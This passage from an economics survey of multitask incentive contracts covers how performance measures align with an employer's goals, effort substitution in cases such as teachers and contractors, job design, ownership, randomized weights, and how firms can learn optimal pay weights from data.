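Every score in a balanced, minimal set has a nonzero weight, so losing any one of them makes the first best unattainable. The three tests in the school example form such a set. Dropping the new reading test reduces the attainable share to a third, and dropping either of the other two reduces it to a half. A firm that cannot write one of its scores into an enforceable contract can still promise a discretionary bonus based on it. Budde shows that combining formal pay with such bonuses can restore the first best, provided the firm values its future dealings enough to keep its promises.

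### Copies and different faults

Suppose a firm adds copies of a measure it already has, with the same sensitivities and independent noise. It should pay on their average, which with n copies has a noise variance of σ²/n. The surplus becomes

½b·b × cos²θ × 1/(1 + rσ²/(n m·m))

As n grows, the noise factor rises to 1 and the squared cosine stays where it was. For the sales job with r = 1:

| Number of copies | Surplus from customer ratings | Surplus from sales figures |
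|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| No limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Copies are useful at first when the original measure is well aligned but noisy. A firm with one customer rating gains 0.15 from adding a second and 0.175 from adding the sales figure, so the two are worth about the same. After ten ratings, an eleventh adds only 0.007, while the sales figure still adds 0.078. If the salesperson were risk-neutral, copies would add nothing. Copies are also easy to rank by their signal-to-noise ratios. Thiele notes in his work on task-specific abilities that this ratio is a sufficient guide only when all the measures give the same information about how the agent divides his effort, as copies do.

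The noise in similar measures is often correlated, which limits the benefit further. For example, a bad week for deliveries can lower all customers' ratings together. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two ratings, averaging can remove at most half of the variance, and no number of ratings yields more than the 0.60 that two independent ratings achieve.

Measures with different faults can raise the squared cosine, but correcting misalignment sometimes requires large, opposing weights. In the school example, weights of −3, 4 and 1 remove all the misalignment, but their squares add up to 26. If rσ² is only 0.1 for each test and the noises are independent, the risk cost is 1.3, more than the whole first-best surplus of 1. The school does better with a compromise:

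| Tests used | Surplus at rσ² = 0.1 | Surplus at rσ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Old reading test and arithmetic | 0.323 | 0.250 |
| The same, plus a copy of the old reading test | 0.325 | 0.269 |
| The same, plus the new reading test instead of the copy | 0.574 | 0.333 |
| New reading test and arithmetic only | 0.474 | 0.327 |

At the lower noise level, the new test adds about a hundred times as much as the copy. At the higher level it adds only about four times as much, because there is too much noise for the school to offset one test against another.

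The figure of 0.574 also depends on a weight of −0.78 on the old reading test, and a teacher could easily lower his pupils' scores to avoid the deduction. If he would do this, the school should drop the old test from the pay formula and accept 0.474. At the higher noise level the old test gets a small positive weight, so the problem doesn't arise.

### Paying for a better measure

Better measures usually cost money. Thiele (2007), in *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies*, studies a principal who has a free but misaligned measure and can pay to improve it. The agent is risk-neutral and his pay cannot be negative, so noise does not reduce the principal's profit and only the angle θ between the measure and her values matters. Her profit before measurement costs is ¼b·b cos²θ.

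The principal should keep spending until the last reduction in the angle costs as much as it adds to profit. Reducing the angle from 10 to 9 degrees adds 0.6 percent of the profit from a perfectly aligned measure, and reducing it from 40 to 39 adds 1.7 percent. Thiele concludes that the worse the free measure is, the more the principal should spend on improving it, although her profit is still lower than if the measure had been better to begin with.

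That conclusion assumes that the free measure is never more than 45 degrees out and that the same spending removes more degrees from a worse measure. Beyond 45 degrees, removing one degree adds less value the worse the measure is, and going from 80 to 79 adds little more than going from 10 to 9. A firm with an almost useless measure may therefore be right not to pay for a small improvement, even though a large one would be very valuable.

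The floor on pay leads the principal to spend less on measurement than would maximize the total surplus, because she ignores the part of the gain that goes to the agent. When the measure is better aligned, she offers a larger bonus, and the agent benefits too. He gets ⅛b·b cos²θ, which is one dollar for every two that she gains before paying for the measurement.

Thiele also compares buying a measure with hiring someone to produce it. A factory that pays for quantity could buy a machine that checks quality, or it could employ an inspector. The inspector's diligence is hard to observe, so the factory has to pay her a bonus, and she too earns more than enough to compensate her for her effort. Hiring her is worthwhile only if she can check quality sufficiently more cheaply than the machine.

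Thiele writes in the abstract of the published version that delegation is better whenever the free measure is sufficiently misaligned. His working paper adds that a more misaligned free measure favours the inspector only if the factory would have her check more intensively than the machine does. When the evidence of her diligence is too imprecise for that, a more misaligned measure favours the machine.

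### Compressing many measures into few scores

Firms often combine their measures into a single score before setting pay. This loses information when the agent has several tasks, but Yoo shows that the principal need not lose any money if she tailors the score to one agent. In the sales job, the best weights are equal, so the firm can add the sales figure to the rating and pay ½ per point of the total.

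The loss comes from using the same composite elsewhere. The table shows what happens when other firms use the sum of sales and rating, each choosing its own rate per point:

| Change from the original sales job | Best surplus with separate weights | Surplus with the shared composite | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesperson is risk-neutral | 1 | 0.96 | 4% |
| Risk aversion is 10 | 0.157 | 0.151 | 4% |
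| After-care is worth 2 | 1.34 | 1.23 | 9% |
| Only after-care has value | 0.21 | 0.10 | 53% |

In these cases, a shared composite works fairly well for people with different attitudes to risk, but it can be very costly for firms with different goals.

Combining measures can also work better than splitting them up badly. *Aggregation and Measurement Errors in Performance Evaluation* describes a production line where aggregate measures do better than measures designed to isolate each worker's contribution. The setting has both production errors, which affect output, and measurement errors, which affect only the recorded figures.

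Suppose two people work in sequence and the firm takes a reading of total output after each stage. Each person's luck has a variance of 0.2, and each reading has an error variance of 1. The difference between the readings isolates the second person's output, but it contains both reading errors, so its noise variance is 2.2. The final total includes the first person's luck but only one reading error, so its noise variance is 1.4. If the firm can predict the first person's effort, the total is the better basis for the second person's pay. The firm can do slightly better by subtracting a sixth of the first reading from the total, which lowers the variance to 1.37.

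## When should a well-measured task carry little or no reward?

A task that is valuable, precisely measured and easy to encourage can still deserve almost no reward if it competes for the agent's time with work that the principal cannot measure. The agent gives up pay on the measured task for every hour he spends on the unmeasured work, so raising the reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured work. This effect, called effort substitution, cannot occur under the cost function used in most of the earlier examples.

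### Paying teachers for test scores

Holmström and Milgrom use the American dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores as an example. Supporters expected such pay to make teachers work harder. Critics expected teachers to drill the tested basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to speak and write well. Some critics preferred a fixed wage.

Let a₁ be the teaching of basic skills and a₂ the teaching of higher-order skills. The test score equals a₁ plus noise of variance σ², and nothing measures a₂. The formula for the best weight uses these symbols:

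- B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of one more unit of each kind of teaching.
- C₁₁ and C₂₂ show how quickly the marginal cost of each task rises as the teacher does more of it.
- C₁₂ shows how much one more unit of either task raises the marginal cost of the other. It is positive if the tasks compete and negative if each makes the other easier.

With a weight of w on the score, the teacher works on basic skills until their marginal cost is w, and on higher-order skills until their marginal cost is zero. Suppose the school raises w slightly and he adds one unit of a₁. That raises the marginal cost of a₂ by C₁₂, so to bring it back to zero he cuts a₂ by C₁₂/C₂₂. The cut in turn lowers the marginal cost of a₁, which on balance has risen by

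D = C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂

so one unit of weight buys 1/D units of basic teaching. Each of those units is worth B₁ to the school, less the B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ it loses in higher-order teaching, and costs the teacher w. The extra risk costs rσ²w per unit of weight. At the best weight the gain equals the cost of risk,

(B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ − w)/D = rσ²w

and therefore

w = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂)/(1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

This is the one-task formula, except that the value of basic teaching is now net of what it displaces, and D replaces the curvature of the cost.

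In the table, B₁, B₂, C₁₁, C₂₂ and rσ² all equal 1, and a teacher on a fixed salary would do one unit of each kind of teaching. The teacher must be willing to do some teaching without a reward for it, since otherwise there would be no higher-order teaching to displace.

| C₁₂ | Best weight on scores | Basic skills | Higher-order skills | Gain over a fixed salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.857 | 2.14 | 1.57 | 0.857 |
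| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.286 | 1.38 | 0.81 | 0.095 |
| 0.9 | 0.084 | 1.44 | 0.60 | 0.022 |
| Towards 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The critics' argument therefore depends on the sign of C₁₂. If teaching children to read fluently makes it easier to teach them to think, the school should reward scores more than it would if the tasks were unrelated.

In the bottom rows, the weight is close to zero, but the teacher's behaviour still changes a great deal. When the tasks are close substitutes, a tiny reward is enough to move half a unit of effort from one task to the other. The school gains nothing from this shift, because the two kinds of teaching are worth the same to it.

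The best weight is negative when B₁ is less than B₂C₁₂/C₂₂. If C₁₂ is 0.5 and higher-order skills are worth 3 instead of 1, the best weight is −0.286, or −0.5 with a noiseless test. The school would then cut the teacher's pay for good scores to free his time for higher-order skills. Because he could easily evade such a deduction, the best workable weight is zero, even if the test is perfectly reliable and the skills it measures are valuable.

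The answer changes if the second task can be measured, even roughly. Suppose the test is noiseless, C₁₂ is 0.5, all the other values are as in the table, and the school can also grade essays for higher-order skills. If the essay grades are noiseless too, both weights should be 1. If rσ² is 1 for the essays, the weights fall to 0.75 on the test and 0.5 on the essays, and if it is 4, they fall to 0.6 and 0.2. The test's weight falls only because the essay grades are noisier.

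As in the one-task model, the school loses almost nothing by lowering a weight slightly below 1. Holmström notes in his lecture that when tasks compete, the lower weight also makes it cheaper to encourage the other task. A firm can encourage a task by paying for it or by paying less for competing tasks.

### The home contractor

Commercial building contracts often reward finishing on time, but home remodelling contracts rarely do, even though delays are common and disruptive. Holmström and Milgrom attribute the difference to how easily buyers can measure quality. Commercial buildings are more standardized, so their buyers can specify and check it, whereas a homeowner cannot easily measure courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail. Another possible reason they mention is that homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would void a clause rewarding timely completion.

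Their first proposition gives conditions under which the best reward for punctuality is exactly zero. Let a₁ be the contractor's attention to the schedule, which the homeowner can measure, and a₂ his attention to care, which she cannot. His cost depends only on the total, a₁ + a₂, and is lowest at some positive total T, so he will work up to T without extra pay but needs a reason to go beyond it. The job is worth nothing if a₂ is zero.

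The proof compares three kinds of weight on punctuality:

- **Zero.** The contractor works T hours and doesn't mind how he divides them, so he follows the homeowner's instructions. She asks for the best split, and the job has positive value.
- **Positive.** An hour on the schedule earns him something and an hour on care earns nothing. He spends no time on care, and the job is worthless. His effort costs at least as much as before, and he may also bear risk.
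- **Negative.** He ignores the schedule and spends T hours on care. The homeowner could have had the same work by asking for it under a fixed wage, without the risk.

Risk aversion plays no essential part, so the fixed wage is optimal even for a risk-neutral contractor.

For example, suppose the job is worth 2√(a₁a₂) and effort costs ½(a₁ + a₂ − 1)². With a fixed wage, the contractor does half a unit of each task and the surplus is 1. If the homeowner could measure both tasks perfectly, the contractor would do one unit of each and the surplus would be 1.5. Paying anything for punctuality alone reduces the value of the job to zero.

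If the principal has a noisy measure of care, she can reward both tasks, but the two weights must be equal or the agent will drop the task that pays less. When punctuality is measured without noise and rσ² is 1 for care, both weights should be ½, and the surplus is 1.25. If rσ² is 9 for care, both weights should be 0.1. Noise in the measure of care therefore lowers the reward for punctuality, even though punctuality is measured perfectly. As the measure of care gets noisier, both weights approach zero, which leaves only the fixed wage.

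The result can fail if care is valuable but not essential. Suppose the job is worth a₁ + 1.2a₂, with the same cost of effort. Under a fixed wage, the homeowner asks for care only and the surplus is 1.2. If she pays a risk-neutral contractor fully for punctuality, he does two units of it and no care. The surplus is then 1.5, so she does better to reward punctuality even though she loses the more valuable task.

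If care is essential but the contractor does no work without a reward, so that effort costs ½(a₁ + a₂)², a fixed wage produces no work and a reward for punctuality produces worthless work. The fixed wage is technically optimal, but only because no scheme creates any value, so the homeowner should not hire him. If care is not essential and the contractor does no work without a reward, the best scheme rewards punctuality by the one-task formula and ignores care.

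The proposition also assumes that the two tasks are perfect substitutes in the contractor's cost. In the teacher example, this is only approximately true, and the best weight is small but positive even when C₁₂ is 0.9. An exact zero is therefore a special case, though the gain from using a nonzero weight may be too small to justify the trouble of running a bonus scheme.

### Monitoring the neglected task

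The most direct remedy is to measure the neglected work better. Holmström and Milgrom note that piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing, and that factories that use them often also monitor quality carefully.

Li and Yang (2018), in *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology*, study where to direct such monitoring without assuming linear pay. In their model, a firm sorts performance data into a limited number of ratings, such as "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory", and sets a wage for each. Finer ratings cost more to produce. With two tasks, the best ratings are based on a score that combines the evidence of hard work on each. The score gives more weight to evidence about a task the more the agent is tempted to shirk it.

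Li and Yang give the example of a cashier who scans items and is supposed to be warm to customers. They fix the number of ratings at two and compute the best contract as the scanner data become more precise. The cashier becomes more afraid to shirk the scanning and less afraid to be cold to customers, and the relative weight on the evidence about warmth rises. They conclude that the firm should shift resources from analysing scanner data to analysing customer feedback.

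The example does not establish that conclusion by itself. Its monitoring cost depends only on the number of ratings, which is fixed, so the firm has no budget to divide between the two kinds of data. The weights also apply to likelihood ratios, which respond more strongly to scanner data as those data become more precise, so a lower weight need not mean that scanning matters less to the rating. Unlike in the teacher's example, the costs of the two tasks, scanning and warmth, are simply added together, so the tasks do not compete for the cashier's energy. They interact because he receives a single rating for both, and the firm must get him to work hard on each.

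### Splitting the job

If one teacher taught basic skills and another taught higher-order skills, the school could reward the first for test scores without drawing effort away from higher-order skills. Holmström and Milgrom analyse this division of tasks with two identical workers and many small tasks, each with its own noisy measure. Each worker's cost depends only on his total effort.

In the linear multitask model, two people should never share responsibility for a task, because rewarding both would expose both to the same noise. The firm can instead divide the shared tasks so that everyone's total effort stays the same and each person bears the risk of fewer measures.

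The second result is that one worker should get the tasks hardest to measure and the other the easiest. The worker with the hard-to-measure tasks should also work less and receive lower commissions. Suppose there are ten tasks that each need one unit of effort, five with a noise variance of 0.1 and five with a variance of 1. Let r = 1 and let a total effort of t cost t²/10. A worker with t tasks then needs a commission of t/5 on each.

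| Division of the tasks | Effort cost | Risk cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five each, in any combination | 5.0 | 2.75 | 7.75 |
| Four hard to measure; the other six | 5.2 | 2.36 | 7.56 |
| Two of each kind; three of each kind | 5.2 | 3.08 | 8.28 |

The unequal workload wastes a little effort, but it lets the firm pay low commissions on most of the noisy measures. Two people with the same abilities therefore end up in quite different jobs.

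Holmström and Milgrom call this a caricature of how firms construct jobs. A factory cannot assign speed to one worker and quality to another if the same action determines both. The result also assumes that the noise in each measure is independent. If the same random shocks affect two tasks, giving them to different people spreads the risk and lets the firm compare their results.

Corts (2007), in *Teams versus individual accountability*, reaches the opposite conclusion about badly measured tasks. His firm has two customers, and serving each one involves two tasks, selling and after-care. The firm can measure only the revenue from each customer, which reflects both tasks. It can make each of two salespeople accountable for one customer, or it can have one person sell to both customers while the other looks after both. Corts calls the second arrangement a team, and under it the firm pays each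 person on both revenues.

A salesperson who handles one customer alone is exposed to less noise, but one commission then has to guide both selling and after-care. In a team, each person does only one task per customer, so the firm can set separate rates for the two tasks. The table assumes that all four tasks are equally valuable and do not interact, and that revenue is three times as sensitive to one task as to the other. The first best is 2.

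| rσ² for the two revenues | Surplus with one customer each | Surplus as a team |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 and 0.25 | 1.56 | 1.77 |
| 1 and 1 | 1.45 | 1.40 |
| 0 and 100 | 0.87 | 1.05 |

In the bottom row, revenue from the second customer is almost useless as a measure. Holmström and Milgrom's rule would give that customer to one person and the well-measured customer to the other. The team does better because each person has one well-measured task with its own rate. The two people also share the badly measured work, which both largely neglect.

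Two of Corts's assumptions explain the disagreement. In his model, nobody works without a reward, so a person who has only badly measured tasks and a flat salary does nothing. Each measure also mixes two tasks, so separating well-measured from badly measured work does not remove misalignment. Corts shows that with risk-neutral agents, the condition for fully removing misalignment applies to each person separately, so the firm generally needs at least as many independent measures as that person has tasks. He uses the same test to show that tasks cannot always be redefined so that each has its own measure. If there are fewer measures than tasks, at least one redefined task has no measure.

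The choice also depends on whether the firm can keep its promises. Mukherjee and Vasconcelos (2010) compare the two arrangements when the firm pays bonuses that no court will enforce. Joint accountability still eases the multitask problem, but it can make the promised bonuses less credible, so only firms that care enough about their reputation choose it.

### Restricting other activities

An employer can also encourage work by removing alternatives to it. Holmström and Milgrom consider personal business during working hours, such as private phone calls. In their model, the employer can ban an activity but cannot limit the time the agent spends on it. The agent's total effort depends only on his commission, so every hour he spends on a permitted personal activity is an hour less for the firm's work.

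Suppose an hour of work is worth 1 to the firm, and t hours of private calls are worth 1.5t − ½t² to the employee. With a commission of 0.8 per hour of work, he makes calls until another hour of them is worth only 0.8 to him, which happens after 0.7 hours. Those calls are worth 0.81 to him and cost the firm 0.7 in lost work, so the firm should allow them. With a commission of 0.2, he would spend 1.3 hours on calls worth 1.11 to him, at a cost to the firm of 1.3, so the firm should ban them. In this example, the firm should allow calls only if the commission is at least 0.5.

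Noisier measurement lowers the best commission and so leads to more bans. On this view, a bureaucracy's rigid rules are a sensible response to work that is hard to measure rather than a sign of bad management. An employer can let a salesperson on commission organize his own day, but not an official on a fixed salary. By the same reasoning, we should expect people who work from home to receive more performance pay, because rules are harder to enforce there.

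The employer may ban an activity that is worth more in total than one it permits, because the decision depends on how much time the employee would spend on the activity after its value to him had fallen below the value of his work. When the employer can measure performance perfectly and pays him its full value, no bans are necessary.

### Changing who owns the asset

Ownership can reward work that no measure reflects. For example, a driver's fares are easy to record, but his care of the car is not. Any commission on fares leads him to neglect the car if the firm owns it, but if he owns it, he bears the loss from neglect himself.

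Holmström and Milgrom's second proposition assumes, like the first, that cost depends only on total effort and that the driver does some work unrewarded. It also assumes that dividing this unrewarded effort between the two tasks creates more surplus than the firm could create with either task alone. An employee should then receive a fixed wage. If independent contracting is better than employment, the contractor should receive a positive commission, because without one he would spend all his time looking after the car, which he owns.

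Suppose fares are worth 2√a₁ and care of the car is worth 2√a₂, and effort again costs ½(a₁ + a₂ − 1)². An employed driver on a fixed wage produces a surplus of 2.83. A risk-neutral owner who keeps all his fares produces the first-best surplus of 3.5. But an owner also bears the risk in the car's resale value, and if that risk alone costs him more than 0.67, employment is better whatever his share of the fares. Noisier fare records also strengthen the case for employment, because the employee's pay does not depend on them.

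Fast-food chains fit this pattern. Holmström and Milgrom report that franchisees, who owned the long-run value of their restaurants, paid royalties of at most 10 percent of sales and kept the rest. Managers of nearly identical restaurants owned by the same chains usually received no explicit reward for sales or profit.

They also cite studies of electronics firms by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein. The best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales force, instead of using independent representatives, was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. The ownership model predicts this if customer goodwill is the asset. The model of outside activities also predicts it, provided firms find it easier to stop employees from selling rival products than to stop independent representatives. The finding therefore does not show which mechanism is at work.

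## What if the principal does not know how the measures respond to effort?

The formulas for the best weights assume that the firm knows what each task is worth and how each measure responds to effort on it. The agent often knows more about this than the firm, and sometimes neither knows enough to calculate the weights.

### An agent who learns the circumstances later

George Baker's 1992 model has one task and one measure. A unit of effort raises the measure by m and is worth b to the principal, but both numbers depend on circumstances. The agent sees the circumstances before he chooses his effort, while the principal knows only their probabilities. For example, a firm might pay a salesperson on monthly revenue. His effort raises revenue much more in months when customers are willing to bring orders forward.

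With the usual cost of ½a², the agent chooses a = wm. Neither party minds risk, so the expected surplus is

wE[mb] − ½w²E[m²]

where E is the average over circumstances. The best weight and the surplus it yields are therefore

w = E[mb]/E[m²]

surplus = ½E[mb]²/E[m²]

In the first best, the agent would do b units of effort and the expected surplus would be ½E[b²]. The best single weight achieves a share of

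E[mb]²/(E[m²]E[b²])

Suppose b is always 2, while m is 1 or 3 with equal chance. Then E[mb] is 4 and E[m²] is 5, so the best weight is 0.8 and the share is 16/20, or 0.8. The salesperson does 0.8 units of work in a slow month and 2.4 in an easy one, although the firm wants 2 in both. He compares the cost of effort with what it adds to his pay, regardless of what the work is worth to the firm, and it adds three times as much when the measure is easy to move.

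This measure has the right sensitivity on average. If m were always 2, a weight of 1 would give the first best. When m varies, a weight of 1 still produces the right average effort, but the third unit of work in an easy month costs more than it is worth. The surplus is therefore only 1.5, compared with 1.6 at a weight of 0.8.

The loss depends on whether the measure is easy to move when the work is valuable:

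| Value of a unit of effort | Best weight | Effort when m = 1 | Effort when m = 3 | Share of first best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 when m = 1, 3 when m = 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Always 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 or 3, unrelated to m | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.64 |
| 3 when m = 1, 1 when m = 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.36 |

The share is the squared cosine from Baker's 2002 paper, with equally likely circumstances in place of tasks. In the second row, it is the squared cosine of the angle between (2, 2) and (1, 3).

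If the firm could see the circumstances, it would set a weight of 2 in slow months and ⅔ in easy ones. It cannot rely on the salesperson to report them, since he would always claim that the month was slow. Adding a fixed payment to the lower weight doesn't help either. A high weight is worth more to him in an easy month, so any payment large enough to make him give it up in an easy month would also make him give it up in a slow one. No menu of linear schemes does better for the firm than a weight of 0.8 in every month.

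### An agent who knows which task is easier

Menus fail for a similar reason when only the agent knows his own abilities. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study an agent with two tasks, where only he knows which one takes him more effort. The firm has a separate noisy measure of each task and wants him to do some of both.

Suppose each unit of work on the harder task adds 1.2 times as much to the agent's effort cost as a unit on the easier one. His effort cost is half the square of (easy work + 1.2 × hard work), so the tasks are perfect substitutes for him. The firm's benefit is a weighted average of his two efforts, with three quarters of the weight on whichever is smaller.

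If both tasks pay the same known rate, the agent does only the one he finds easier. He is willing to do both only if the firm pays exactly 1.2 times as much for the harder one. But if the firm offers two schemes, one for each type of agent, he chooses the scheme that pays extra for his easier task and does only that task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of known linear schemes can get both types to work on both tasks.

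Their remedy is to keep the weights uncertain. In the simplest version, the firm announces a commission and says that a coin toss will decide which of the two measures it applies to. The average reward is the same for each task, so a risk-neutral agent would still do only the easy one. A risk-averse agent hedges. If he has done more of the easy task, he will be poorer when the coin favours the hard task, and money is then worth more to him. With risk aversion r and commission β, he adjusts his effort until

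exp(rβ × gap) = 1.2

where the gap is the difference between his two efforts. The left side is how much more he values an extra dollar when the coin favours the hard task, and the right side is how much more that task costs him. Greater risk aversion or a higher commission narrows the gap.

With r = 4 and independent noises of variance 0.02, the best commission is about 0.78, and the agent does 0.19 units of easy work and 0.13 units of hard work. The next table compares this with the best menu of known weights. The noise variance changes with r to keep their product constant, so the profit from known weights stays the same. The figures are for a firm that also puts the best smaller weight, positive or negative, on the measure that loses the toss.

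| Scheme | Profit, as a share of what the firm could earn if it knew which task was easier |
|---|---|
| Best menu of known weights | 52% |
| Coin toss, r = 1 | 43% |
| Coin toss, r = 4 | 71% |
| Coin toss, r = 8 | 79% |

Opacity raises the risk cost, mainly because the agent's pay depends on one noisy measure instead of two, so the noise no longer averages out. At r = 4, the total risk cost under opacity is 0.025. If the firm knew which task was easier, it could get the same total effort with known weights at a risk cost of 0.012. The coin toss itself accounts for only 0.001 of the difference, because the agent has hedged against it.

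Ederer and colleagues show that known weights are better unless the agent has private information about which task is easier, he is risk-averse enough to hedge, and the firm wants balance more strongly than he prefers the easy task. When all three conditions hold, uncertain weights do almost as well as full knowledge in some extreme cases, such as when the two tasks are almost equally hard. Known weights do badly in that case because even a tiny private preference is enough to make an agent drop one task entirely.

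The comparison covers only schemes that are linear after the coin toss. The paper acknowledges that a sufficiently elaborate nonlinear scheme with no randomness could give the agent the same incentives more cheaply, but it defends the coin toss on the grounds that people can understand it.

The firm can also choose the measure after seeing the results, rather than commit to a fair coin toss. This gives the agent another reason to balance his effort, because the firm is less likely to pay on the task he has favoured. School examinations rely on the same idea, since pupils who don't know the questions in advance are safest covering the whole syllabus. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood used this analogy in 2004 to argue for more randomness in assessing English hospitals.

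### Why ordinary regression gives the wrong weights

A firm may also not know what each task is worth to it. Zuo (2024), in *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments*, proposes a way to find out. The firm deals with a series of agents and, for each one, records the weights it offered, one signal per task, and the benefit it eventually received. Each signal equals the agent's effort on that task on average. The agents are risk-neutral and respond to the weights.

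Agents' costs may differ, and the firm does not know them. It knows only the number k that describes how costs scale: doubling every effort multiplies the cost by 2ᵏ. The best weights are then b/k for every agent, so the firm only needs to estimate b. At the agent's best choice, his marginal costs equal the weights, and Euler's theorem for functions that scale this way implies that his expected pay is k times his effort cost. The firm therefore keeps b·a − kc(a), which is largest when his marginal costs are b/k. For quadratic costs, this is the weight of b/2 that appeared in the worst-case argument for linear pay.

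Regressing the benefit on the signals misestimates the value of effort because the firm sees noisy signals instead of the effort agents chose. Suppose there is one task, each unit of effort adds b = 2 to the benefit, and effort costs the agent ½a². The firm offers half its agents a commission of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, so they do 0.5 and 1.5 units of effort. Effort then has a variance of 0.25. If the signal's noise has a variance of 0.75, only a quarter of the signal's variance comes from effort, and the regression slope is 0.5, a quarter of the true value. A firm that used this estimate would set a commission of 0.25 when the best one is 1, and would earn 0.44 per agent instead of 1.

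The error can also be in the opposite direction. If the effort were worth nothing but the same luck moved both the signal and the benefit, the slope would be 0.75.

Comparing the two groups of agents avoids both errors. The average benefit rises from 1 in the first group to 3 in the second, and the average signal rises from 0.5 to 1.5. The benefit therefore rises by 2 for each unit of signal, which is the true value. Luck has the same average in both groups, so it does not affect the difference between them. The commission is what econometricians call an instrument, a variable that shifts effort but is unrelated to the noise.

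With d tasks, the firm needs to vary the weights in d independent directions. If it always raised every commission by the same proportion, it could not tell which task had produced the extra benefit. The estimate comes from requiring that the unexplained benefit, y − b·x, have no association with any of the weights:

estimate of b = (W′X)⁻¹W′Y

Each row of W holds the weights offered to one agent, and the matching rows of X and Y hold his signals and the benefit. This is a method-of-moments estimator, which means it chooses b so that certain averages in the data match the theory's predictions.

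### What the method guarantees

Zuo shows that if the firm varies the weights across T agents, the error in its estimate of b is of order √(d/T), ignoring logarithmic factors. Experimenting costs money because most of the trial weights are wrong. Zuo's method uses random weights for the first d√T agents and then b/k, with the estimated b, for everyone else. Its regret, the cumulative loss compared with using the best weights from the start, is of order d√T, and no method can guarantee slower growth. The average loss per agent therefore halves each time the number of agents quadruples.

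One step of the proof is incomplete. It shows that the weights and the signals each vary in every direction, but the estimator requires them to vary together, which doesn't follow because noise alone can make the signals vary. The step holds if costs are quadratic and the firm offers d independent sets of weights equally often.

The firm can learn much faster if it has two separate signals of each effort, such as ratings from two customers, because it can use one as an instrument for the other. If agents differ enough in ability, their efforts vary without any experiment, so the firm can always offer the weights it currently thinks best. Its regret then grows only logarithmically with the number of agents. But the noise in the second signal must be uncorrelated with the noise in the benefit, and a market-wide slump could easily affect both.

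### When the sensitivities are unknown too

Zuo's firm knows that each signal reflects exactly one task. In the sales job, a firm might not know how far the customer rating reflects selling. The same kind of experiment still works in the linear model, because the general formula

w = (MM′ + rΣ)⁻¹Mb

never uses M or b separately. Under weights w, the average readings are MM′w and the average value is (Mb)·w, so the firm can estimate both MM′ and Mb by changing one weight at a time:

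| Change in the sales job | Average sales | Average rating | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the weight on sales by 0.1 | +0.10 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| Raise the weight on the rating by 0.1 | +0.05 | +0.125 | +0.15 |

Dividing the responses by 0.1 gives every entry of MM′ and Mb. The variation among identical people paid on the same weights gives Σ, so only r has to come from elsewhere. The approach also works if tasks differ in cost or interact, since the responses already include those effects. It requires the firm to observe the value eventually, even if too late to base anyone's pay on it.

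This also solves Baker's problem. In the example with b = 2, raising the weight by 0.1 raises the average value by 0.4 and the average reading by 0.5. The ratio of these increases, 0.8, is the best weight, so the firm does not need to know how often the measure is easy to move.

Georgiadis and Powell (2022), in *A/B Contracts*, develop this idea for one task without assuming linear pay. In their example, a company sells knives door to door. It makes $20 on each set before paying the seller $8, and each seller sells 10 sets. Raising the piece rate by $1 costs the company $10 per seller on existing sales and leaves it $11 on each extra set. The raise is therefore worthwhile only if each seller sells at least 0.91 more sets. The company can find out whether they would by running a randomized trial, but not from sales records under the current rate.

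"A/B Contracts", by George Georgiadis and Michael Powell, proves that if the firm knows how agents value money, one trial of a different scheme is enough to find the best small change to the current one, even if the new scheme is nonlinear. Finding the best larger change requires further assumptions about costs and the distribution of output. Using data from an online experiment by Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope, they calculate that a single trial would let a firm capture about 68 percent of the profit gain available with full knowledge. With several tasks, the firm needs to try additional schemes to learn how agents shift effort between them.

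### Later work on learning linear schemes

Most later work studies a single share of output instead of weights on several measures. Høgsgaard (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts*, considers a firm that runs a pilot with a sample of agents and can calculate its average profit from them under any share. To come within ε of the best profit with probability 1 − δ, the firm needs a sample of order ln(1/δ)/ε². This sample size doesn't depend on how many actions the agents can choose from, and it matches a known lower bound. Learning about every share at once takes about as many agents as learning about one, because expected output can only rise as the share rises.

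The theorem's rate is more useful than its guarantee. If output lies between 0 and 1 and both ε and δ are 0.05, the theorem requires about 12 million agents, though Høgsgaard did not try to make the constants small.

Learning is slower when the firm has to experiment on one agent at a time and agents may switch abruptly between actions. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) gives a regret of order S^(2/3) after S agents for linear schemes, and a regret close to proportional to S for general schemes with bounded payments. *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* (2026) shows that the exact rate for these general schemes is S^(n/(n + 1)) with n possible outcomes, so the exponent is ⅔ for two outcomes and 0.9 for nine. A firm that uses only linear pay may give up some profit, but it can learn the best linear scheme much sooner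 when there are many outcomes.

The slower √T growth of regret in Zuo's result depends on agents adjusting their effort smoothly, so that a small error in the weights causes a much smaller loss. It also depends on each agent responding honestly to the current offer, but a salesperson who expects to be there next year has a reason to respond in whatever way leads the firm to choose weights he likes. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) describes work on agents who manipulate a principal's learning in this way. It notes that without some restriction on how agents respond, regret must grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the firm's average loss never disappears, however long it experiments.

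## Do the predictions hold for people and firms?

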